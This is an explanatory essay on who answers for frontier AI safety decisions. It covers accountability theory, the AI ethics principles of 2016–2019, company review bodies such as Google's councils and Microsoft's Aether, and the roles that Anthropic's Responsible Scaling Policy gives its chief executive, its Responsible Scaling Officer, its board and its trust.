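# Who answers for AI safety decisions: named decision-makers in frontier safety frameworks and shared responsibility under AI principles

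## What accountability for an AI decision means

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Before each release, someone has to judge whether the model is safe enough. Companies described the qualities a system should have in their early public statements on AI ethics, but seldom said who was responsible for this judgment. Since 2023, many developers have published rules for making the decision, and some have assigned it to a committee or a single officer. Whether that makes anyone accountable for the result depends on what accountability involves.

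A company may have to decide what to do with a newly trained model when the evidence is unclear on whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports that OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at a model that gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. In February 2025, OpenAI judged that systems like its research tool Deep Research were, before safeguards, "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help of this sort.

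Many people take part in the decision to release a model. Evaluators run the tests. Safety staff interpret the scores and propose safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Product leads have promised customers a launch date. The chief executive may approve the release or merely hear about it, and the directors may see a summary. Suppose the company releases the model and a customer uses it to make a pathogen. The evaluators can say that they reported their scores. The safety staff recommended safeguards, the product leads heard no order to stop, and the chief executive relied on experts who raised no objection. The directors never had a vote. All of these statements may be true without identifying who made the decision.

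### Principles and frameworks

AI principles are a company's or institution's general statement of values for AI, such as fairness, safety and accountability. The main wave of them came between 2016 and 2019. They tell engineers and executives what to care about. But if the safety staff and the product leads in the example disagree, the safety staff can cite the principles on avoiding harm, the product leads can cite those on doing good, and neither side gains the power to decide.

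A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and deciding whether to train or release them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. A typical framework sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Nine of the twelve developers also set conditions for halting a deployment. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but it used the word broadly, to cover both Anthropic's designation of a responsible officer and Cohere's publication of guides for its customers.

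California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, so an account of who decides may no longer be accurate after a revision.

### Accountability and responsibility

People have long complained that the word "accountability" is used loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wrote that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, wanted to find out whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone, so he needed a definition that an institution could fail to meet. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", or overseer, in which the actor is obliged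 to explain and justify his or her conduct, the overseer can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

In the example, the chief executive would have to give the directors the test results and the reasons for release. The directors could ask why the company launched before the second round of tests had finished. They could then judge the answer and, if they found it bad, cut the chief executive's pay, dismiss the chief executive or block the next launch. If the chief executive had no obligation to explain, the directors would get only the information the chief executive chose to send. They also need to be able to ask questions so that they can challenge the explanation.

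Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, or whether explanation, debate and judgment are enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of consequences, even if the overseer never imposes any, separates being held to account from merely providing information. He avoids the narrower word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still secures redress. He also counts bad publicity and a veto over the actor's decision as consequences. Someone other than the overseer can impose the consequence, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to act on it.

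Several things that companies call accountability fail this test. Publishing safety results makes a developer transparent and gives an overseer information it may need, but publication alone does not oblige any particular body to examine the results. Consulting outside experts before a launch lets them give their views but does not give them the right to judge the outcome. Control is broader than accountability, because a board can steer a chief executive through orders or bonuses without ever asking for an explanation.

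Responsibility, in the sense of a duty to act, also differs from accountability. An evaluator has a duty to test carefully whether or not anyone will ask about it afterwards. If a company declares that safety is everyone's responsibility, it gives all its staff a duty but may make none of them accountable. Conversely, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that people who did not directly cause a harm, such as corporate officers, may still be designated to answer for it because of their place in the hierarchy.

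### The problem of many hands

Bovens's definition needs an actor, who is often hard to identify in a large organisation. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual responses were to blame the person at the top or the whole group, and Thompson held that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and whether that person could have done otherwise.

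The product lead in the example could argue that her deputy would have approved the launch if she had not. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse clears her, it must also clear the deputy and everyone else who might have stepped in, leaving nobody responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if, with no substitute available, the outcome would have depended on it. He also holds that executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not specifically foresee, so long as mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. By this standard, a chief executive who allows one week for weapons testing could not excuse a missed result by saying it was unexpected.

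This recovers a good deal of individual responsibility, but Thompson concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a banking collapse can still exceed everyone's fair shares of blame combined. He therefore proposes that organisations designate particular people, in advance, to watch for structural faults and correct them or recommend changes. If those people neglect the task, everyone knows whom to blame. Naming a release decision-maker in a frontier safety framework is similar, though Thompson's appointees look after the organisation's design, while a release decision-maker rules on one model at a time.

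Bovens describes four ways an outsider can assign responsibility when many people may be to blame. A court can hold the organisation itself responsible without identifying individuals. A parliament usually holds the person at the top responsible. An overseer could also hold any member liable for everything, which is quick but, Bovens thinks, seldom fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. The fourth option is to judge people by their own contributions, as medical tribunals do with doctors. This is morally the most satisfactory, but someone has to work out what each person contributed, which is hard when many people were involved. Naming the decision-maker beforehand removes part of that work.

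In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, describe the four levels at which she found it. A software company may have nobody who is responsible for all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a program. The program relies on other programs, which have their own faults, and it can be hard to tell a fault in the code from a fault in the hardware. Machine learning divides the work further. One team may frame the task and choose the data, another may train the model, and a third may monitor it in use. The starting point may also be a model that another company trained.

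Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software firms own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues observe that machine learning has strengthened the excuse about bugs, because some error really is inherent in a statistical system. If the filter in the example let one dangerous request through, its builders could truthfully say that no filter catches everything. That would explain the single failure, but not why a person at the company chose to rely on a filter with that failure rate.

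In psychological experiments on diffusion of responsibility, people act less readily when others share the duty. If this carries over to companies, sharing responsibility among many people may also do harm before anything goes wrong.

### Deciding, advising, checking and overseeing

Job titles are a poor guide to who holds which power. The decider can release the model or hold it back. An adviser makes recommendations, which the decider may overrule. A checker examines whether the evidence is sound or whether staff followed the procedure, and may report a failure without having the power to stop anything. An overseer questions the decider and can impose consequences. A "safety board" might have any of these roles, and a company can describe an advisory group in terms that make it sound like a decider.

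The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), divides responsibility in a similar way. It gives the management of severe risks, which it calls ownership, to the executives who run research or product development, so the people who want a launch must manage its dangers. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not also run the businesses that create the risk. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role gives assurance that the process is adequate, and a board committee or another independent body provides oversight. Smaller companies have lighter requirements and may assign oversight to one director.

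Such a scheme may not give anyone the power to stop a launch. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that building, checking and stopping are now done by different parties with no structure to connect them, since companies build and decide while independent evaluators can look and warn. Even an evaluator with excellent evidence can't change a decision without a way to reach the decision-maker or whoever oversees them.

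### Four questions

Bovens asked of any arrangement who gives the account, to whom, about what conduct, and why the actor feels obliged to give it. For a release decision the conduct is already fixed, and what tends to vary is how much of it the overseer can see. The sense of obligation is hard to observe from outside, whereas the consequences are easier to look up. That gives four questions to put to a company's rules:

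1. Who decides?
2. To whom does that person answer?
3. What does the overseer get to see?
4. What happens if the decision was wrong?

Suppose first that the company in the example has not named an owner. Its policy is that "leadership" approves a launch after the relevant teams review it. Real policies come close to this. Meta's framework leaves approval to "a leadership team", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored it at 25% for reporting its governance structure, because Meta gave too little detail about which bodies take part.

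Suppose nine people meet and agree to launch a model, and the minutes record the agreement but no names. The directors can summon the chief executive, who will accurately answer that the meeting decided. The directors also see a launch summary, written by the product team, that reduces the safety staff's reservation to half a sentence. If the model later helps someone make a pathogen, a court may order the company to pay damages, but all nine people may keep their jobs.

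Now suppose that under the policy the chief executive decides, after written advice from the head of safety. (Anthropic's policy pairs its chief executive with a Responsible Scaling Officer.) One named person now makes the decision, and the nine people become advisers. The answers to the other questions may not have changed. If the chief executive controls the board, he answers to people he can replace. The directors will also see only his case for release if all their information comes from him.

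Thompson warns that overseers learn most about an organisation from friends and long experience inside it, which erodes their independence. An outside body is more independent, but its knowledge depends on what the company must hand over, and when. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, developers give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally without redactions, by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim version. The office can use that report to question a release but has little time to prevent one.

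Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the chief executive complete a record before acting. It would state the source of the evidence, the objections and who raised them, who made the decision, and whether the company could still stop or undo the release. The overseer would read all of it. The record also helps clarify what "wrong" means in the last question. They want a review to judge the decision by whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. If a rule punished only bad outcomes, an executive could avoid punishment by refusing every hard case, like the surgeon in their comparison who keeps his death rate low by turning away sick patients.

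A record that names the decision-maker still gives only answerability, in their terms, until someone can act on it. For a model that might help build a weapon, the timing of consequences matters as much as their severity. Bovens treats accountability as essentially retrospective and relies on actors to behave better because they expect questions later. That gives some protection when the harm is a misspent budget. But directors whose only power is to dismiss the chief executive after an outbreak would be using it too late. In a case like this, the most important consequence is a veto they can use before the release.

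## The AI principles of 2016–2019 and the case for shared responsibility

The companies, governments and professional associations that published AI principles between 2016 and 2019 worried mainly about discrimination, privacy and physical injury, and seldom about a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Their principles are still relevant to who answers for such a model, because most of them make everyone involved responsible. Some people who did ethics work at AI companies in those years wanted to spread responsibility even more widely.

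### Who decides in the texts

In September 2016, several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to work out good practice together. Conn (2016) reported in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* that its first co-chairs came from DeepMind and Microsoft. Partnership on AI's *Tenets* are eight commitments, each beginning with "we", meaning the members collectively. In the fourth, the members say they believe AI research should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders". This is not accountability by Bovens's definition, because a broad range of stakeholders can't summon anyone, demand an explanation or impose a consequence.

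Google wrote its principles after a protest by its employees. According to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, more than 4,000 of them had signed a letter asking the company to stop work on Project Maven, a military project to analyse drone footage. In June 2018 the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven objectives for AI and a list of applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google called the objectives "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. Under the first, the company would go ahead where it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, but it did not designate anyone to make that judgment. Another objective, "Be accountable to people", promised systems designed to offer users feedback,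 explanations and appeal. It gave nobody a way to question the executive who had launched a system.

OpenAI's Charter, also from 2018, contains a more specific promise. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI did not state who would estimate that chance or who would order its staff to stop. It also declared that its primary fiduciary duty, a legal term for a duty to act in someone else's interest, was to humanity. Humanity as a whole cannot sue over a breach, as the beneficiaries of such a duty normally can.

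In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a newer set of five principles under his own name. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone. The principles do not specify who makes any of OpenAI's own decisions, which the company does in its Preparedness Framework.

ConductAtlas' *Aether Committee* lists Microsoft's principles as fairness, reliability, privacy, security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. The summary describes them as voluntary commitments that give individual users no legally enforceable rights.

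The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, came closer to saying who was responsible. In May 2019 its ministers adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Its accountability principle says that "AI actors" should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their roles and the context. The Recommendation defines AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's life, from planning to retirement. In the weapons example, that covers the evaluators, the safety staff, the product leads and the chief executive. OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* explains accountability as an expectation that these people will make sure the system works properly and will demonstrate it, for instance by documenting key decisions. It doesn't specify who should oversee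 them, partly because the OECD was writing for governments, which could appoint overseers themselves. In 2024 the OECD moved a requirement to keep decisions traceable into the accountability principle, which would at least help an overseer find out who had made them.

### What 84 guidelines had in common

These five texts are typical of the period. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of ethical guidelines, 19 of them from private companies and 18 from government agencies. They coded the documents for values and found eleven, none of which appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility in 60. The responsibility count is broad because it includes any document that mentioned accountability, liability or acting with integrity.

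Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines rarely defined responsibility. Those that identified who was responsible variously named AI developers, designers, "institutions" or "industry". They also differed on whether an AI system itself should be held accountable, as a person would be, or only humans. Some recommended that the parties settle liability in advance, for instance in contracts, while others focused on examining the processes that lead to harm or stressed the duty to blow the whistle. Thirteen of the documents did not specify an audience.

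A company could therefore have held its engineers, itself, or the whole industry responsible, and cited a guideline to support any of these choices. The survey supports only the conclusion that people agreed responsibility mattered but not on who had it. It covers only published texts, so it can't show how any company made its decisions in practice.

### The case for sharing responsibility

Many people may have worked on the camera system a power plant buys to detect intruders, and any of them can introduce a fault. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, describe a possible supply chain in which academics publish a method, open-source programmers turn it into a free pretrained model, an integrator trains the model further on the plant's own equipment, and the plant's staff may adapt it again.

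The last party in an AI supply chain may never learn of a risk in the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, they may not know that they have created one, or the risk may appear only when the parts interact. A single owner at the end of the chain would then be responsible for faults they could not have seen. The paper proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, although the regulated firm that uses the system would remain primarily responsible.

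Much the same is true inside one company. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observes that people can rarely trace a problem in an AI system to a single team member or action. He concludes that responsibility has to extend across the network of people who influenced the system's design, training and configuration. He also objects to blaming ethical failures on individuals, because this draws attention away from the organisation and its business model. A company could use a named owner to do this, by dismissing one executive and keeping the practices that caused the harm.

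Making one person responsible for safety may also lead everyone else to stop caring about it. The technical lead at a firm that builds virtual-reality software for defence clients told Widder and Nafus that program managers were a buffer between the engineers and the users, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work. He was describing an ordinary division of labour, but a safety officer might have the same effect. If the head of safety must approve every model, an evaluator who notices something odd outside her assigned tests may leave it for him to find.

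People doing ethics work inside companies had a further reason to want more colleagues involved, since an effort that depends on one committed person may end when that person leaves. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 of these people in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and eleven did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some had left their employers by the time the paper was ready. When asked about an ideal future, interviewees described companies where every employee would understand the risks and several departments would share accountability for them. Google was already encouraging something similar. In its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), it invited all employees to take part in the responsible development of AI and reported that more than 10,000 had taken training on unfair bias.

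Most of these arguments support giving many people a duty to look for problems and report them, but not sharing the decision itself. An evaluator can be responsible for the quality of her tests while one executive is responsible for the release. The worry that others would stop caring does count against naming any decision-maker, but one engineer's remark about program managers is weak evidence for it.

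### What happened when nobody owned the work

Mittelstadt's main objection to the principles rests on a comparison with medicine, where similar general principles have had real influence. He argues that medicine has four things that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients a fiduciary duty, whereas developers of commercial AI owe theirs to shareholders. Doctors can also draw on a long professional history, including rules that followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Their profession has ethics committees and review boards experienced in turning principles into rules for particular cases. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body such as the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can usually keep working.

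Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional codes, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour by itself. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. He argues that signing up to a vague code places no burden on a developer and can immediately improve its reputation.

Naming a decision-maker would solve only part of this. It would give a company someone to enforce the code against, but that executive would still owe a duty to shareholders, and no licensing board could strike him off. Mittelstadt went further and recommended licences for the developers of high-risk systems, independent audits, and binding accountability structures for whole organisations and sectors. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), written by Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru of Google, among others,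 acknowledged the criticism that principles were vague and gave little means of accountability. It proposed a more modest use for them, as the standard against which a company's internal auditors should check a system before launch.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, with jobs ranging from engineering to law and marketing. Of the 26, 21 were in the United States. One had tried to raise fairness problems and kept running into the question "Whose job is this?" A data scientist who volunteered with an ethics team had seen ethical concerns, but more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny. Most commonly, companies acted only in response to pressure from the press or the law. Because roles were unclear, staff could neglect the work without consequences. Interviewees who hoped for distributed accountability were working in companies where responsibility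 was already diffuse, and they complained about the result. They also wanted structure, such as mandatory reviews before a release.

Rakova and colleagues then ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed a fictional company with these problems. Several groups asked for the power to veto an AI system. They wanted people at many levels to have it, including individual employees (through whistleblower protections), oversight committees, investors and directors, and they wanted no other consideration to override it. This is a demanding form of shared responsibility, and it would make a release hard to approve, since any one of these people or bodies could block it.

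Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone outside their team should deal with it. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. He had not made the gun, so he did not know how he could stop the harm. Another had assembled machine-translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because other people had built it, and he believed that the client who deployed the service was responsible for biased translations. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he believed to be a fact, not making excuses.

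Both studies recruited partly through contacts and referrals, so they can't show how common these attitudes are. Widder and Nafus also looked mostly at software that passes between organisations. A frontier developer trains, tests and releases its own model, so the handovers that matter are between its teams. Later papers tend to repeat the finding. *No One to Blame* (2026), for example, lists shared responsibility inside organisations among the conditions that leave nobody answerable, citing Widder and Nafus. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment.

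Widder and Nafus drew on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", in which people start from their own position and work out what they owe to those around them. An engineer would have to talk to the people who supplied the parts and the people who would use the result, but would not have to foresee every possible misuse of a component, as some ethics checklists seem to require. This is more precise than telling everyone to care about everything. But Widder and Nafus did not conclude that companies should put one person in charge, and located accountability doesn't settle who decides when the engineer and the customer disagree.

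### The review bodies behind the principles

Some companies did have people who could decide. Six months after publishing its principles, Google announced a review structure with three groups. A responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists and lawyers, made the initial assessments. Senior experts from across the parent company gave technical advice. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including those that affected several products. By then Google had completed more than 100 reviews. Most of the projects were in line with the principles, but Google changed some, such as research on reading speech from video, and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions.

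These groups did more than advise. According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, and their decision can become a precedent for later cases. If several products might be affected, the executive council decides. In other slides, hosted by Japan's communications ministry, Google described the council's role less forcefully, as a body that staff consult on sensitive cases, and said that product areas own their review processes. A product area that runs its own review is checking its own work, although the central team was supposed to guide it.

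Outsiders could not tell who had made a particular decision. 9to5Google noted that Google did not publicly name the leaders or members of the three groups. Google reported the number of reviews and a few examples, which made it somewhat more transparent, but it gave no outside body the right to question the reviewers. Executive councils continued after this period, and Google DeepMind now uses its own for frontier models.

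Microsoft began in 2016 by setting up the Aether Committee to advise its senior leaders on questions raised by AI. The company made its own decisions about customer contracts, but the committee's advice influenced them. *Presentation (2018) on Aether Committee, with slide*, a page on the website of the Microsoft scientist Eric Horvitz, records that the committee's reviews of sensitive uses led the company to decline some contracts and limit others.

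According to the same account, several of Aether's functions, including the review of sensitive uses, moved to a new Office of Responsible AI in 2019. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* dates the office to 2018 and attributes its creation to Aether's limited ability to change things. Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's lawyer, has headed the office since July 2019. She described it to ITPro as the "governance complement" to Aether's advice. The office wrote and enforced company-wide rules, with support from Aether's experts.

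Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how one set of face recognition proposals went through review. An employee submits the proposals through a central intake tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", a staff member with special duties for such cases, gathers the facts with the office and the product team and looks for an earlier ruling on something similar. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to Aether's working group on sensitive uses. Microsoft (2021) defended relying on case-by-case review by arguing that no set of rules written in advance could cover every situation.

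Microsoft had a named officer for responsible AI years before the first frontier safety framework. Natasha Crampton became its first Chief Responsible AI Officer, according to UN Global Compact's *Natasha Crampton*. By 2023 two more executives, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, oversaw a Responsible AI Council, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023) reported. Crampton's office governed the process and reviewed sensitive uses, and all three executives answered to Microsoft. These arrangements differed from a rule under which one person approves or refuses a model that crosses a known danger threshold.

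### Who answered for three decisions at Google

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which included the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns. Google (2019) wanted the council to consider difficult questions and provide "a diverse set of perspectives". It could make recommendations, as NDTV's *Google Launches Global Council to Advise on AI and Tech Ethics* reported, but it had no power over any product. Employees soon petitioned Google to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it.

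Walker (2019), then Google's head of global affairs, announced the council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Google later added a note to his post saying that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment". The note does not name who chose the members or who decided to close the council. Google could dissolve the council in nine days because it was an adviser that existed at the company's discretion. An overseer would also have little hold over the company if the company could abolish it that quickly.

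The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, began with a dispute over who had made a decision about a research paper. Their team was a research group separate from the three review groups. In late 2020, Gebru and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what exactly they had objected to, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru maintains that the company fired her.

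Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff the paper had not met the company's standard for publication. He said Google had refused Gebru's conditions, which included telling her who the reviewers were. Pichai later apologised to employees for the doubts the episode had raised about their place at the company, and promised to look into what had happened. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files out of the company.

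Two named executives therefore gave explanations, and the bad publicity was a consequence in Bovens's sense. The paper's reviewers, however, remained anonymous to its author. Google had committed to open inquiry in its principles but had appointed no one to hear a researcher's complaint that it had broken that commitment. Gebru and Mitchell could still criticise Google's technology in public, but they could no longer challenge it from inside the company. The same loss occurred again when safety leaders left other developers.

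In February 2025 Google published new principles that dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, including its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a signed post. They pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in developing it, and that companies and governments should work together on aims including national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

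When Google removed the weapons pledge, the public had two names and a set of reasons, more than it had when the advisory council closed. No one outside Google had to approve the change, and the employees whose protest came before the pledge had no vote on removing it. Google had said in 2018 that it might adapt its approach as it learned.

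## Anthropic: the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assigns its main safety decisions to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff responsible for implementing the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under version 3.4 of the policy (2026), in force since 8 July, they decide together whether the company has assessed its models' risks adequately and whether its plans to develop or release them can go ahead.

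The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) also have a role, but in most cases they learn of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect most of its directors. According to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, when the trust began, trustees served one-year terms and voted on who would join them, so the chief executive did not choose them.

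### From draft report to decision

Anthropic explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available Anthropic models, and some that only its staff use, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic has to explain in each report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why.

One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Anthropic plans to protect any such model with safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones, including its filters. For such a model, the company's own experts run the tests and draft the report. Other staff then comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. An evaluator who thinks the filters faced only easy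 tests can object at this stage. Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too, but has not promised to do so every time.

The chief executive and the RSO then receive the report and the comments, and make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting development or release plans. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the LTBT, with their decision and the internal comments.

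The directors should therefore learn of the evaluator's objection, but only after the decision. The policy does not specify whether they get the full comments or a summary.

Anthropic attached these steps to Risk Reports, which it does not publish with every new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new one. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used only by its staff could pose significantly greater risks than those models. The RSO's general duties include approving releases, so the officer still has a say between reports. The policy does not commit Anthropic to notifying the board of a release between reports. For some internal models that staff began using between reports, the next Risk Report must describe how the company decided to allow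 that use and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

### When the board and the trust must approve

The chief executive and the RSO need the explicit approval of both the board and the LTBT for the Risk Report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for an argument based on the risk that other developers pose anyway. For example, if a rival has already released a model that gives the same help with weapons and has weaker filters, Anthropic could argue that withholding its own model would protect hardly anyone.

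Anthropic must also disclose more when it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on this argument. The report must then compare the company's safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, and describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

This argument deserves more suspicion than others because every developer can make it about every other developer, and all of them could use it to release models they consider dangerous. The exception also gives two bodies a veto before a release.

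However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. The RSO makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so the decision would probably fall to the RSO, one of the two people whose authority the exception limits. The two could also avoid the exception by arguing that the model's risk is low in absolute terms. A director who read the report afterwards might disagree, but Anthropic could have released the model by then.

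The board's approval is also less independent than the trust's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, Dario Amodei is a director and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require either of them to abstain. The trustees have no shares to protect, and the report needs their approval as well as the board's.

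### The officer's duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO, and notes that there may be others:

1. proposing updates to the policy when needed;
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments;
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether it gets enough resources;
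5. receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance;
6. making judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The RSO therefore both makes decisions and checks them. The officer approves a release, interprets the rules that apply to it, and may later receive a complaint that the approval broke those rules. This makes it easy to find out whom to ask about a decision, but it also gives the person with the most authority over compliance a personal interest in finding that the company complied.

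Both people Anthropic has publicly named as RSO also held other senior jobs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, held the post for the first year. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). At the same time, the company advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams that had to comply, which suggests that it expected someone else to do much of the daily work. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a new RSO since then. Version 3.4 describes what the RSO may do but does not name the officer.

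A chief technology officer or chief science officer helps to build the models that an RSO has to judge. The European Union's code of practice would keep the jobs of building and judging apart. A co-founder may find it easier than a compliance officer to refuse a chief executive, because his standing in the company doesn't depend on the post, but he has also spent years building the company with that chief executive. Anthropic told investors that its seven co-founders, including Amodei, McCandlish and Kaplan, would be the initial members of a company holding 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Those votes do not extend to the directors whom the trust elects.

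### Checks on the officer

An employee who believes Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name. Anthropic promises more than one possible recipient, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The company commits to investigate promptly, correct the problem if it confirms the report, and protect the employee from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and must notify the board promptly if it confirms one that involves a material safety risk.

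The evaluator in the example could use these channels if she thought the RSO had ignored her objection, but she would need to allege a breach of the policy. It's less clear that she could complain if she only thought the RSO had judged the evidence badly. The policy has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive, and it does not require the director who receives complaints about the RSO to be independent of management.

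A separate document sets out the reporting procedure in more detail. Anthropic published an updated version in March 2026, which added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that the procedure covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the procedure, according to AIWI.

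Two other checks don't require a complaint. Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who might notice if the public version leaves out something important. Until July 2026, it promised the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could find that staff never had a chance to comment on a report, but would not consider whether the chief executive and the RSO were right to approve it.

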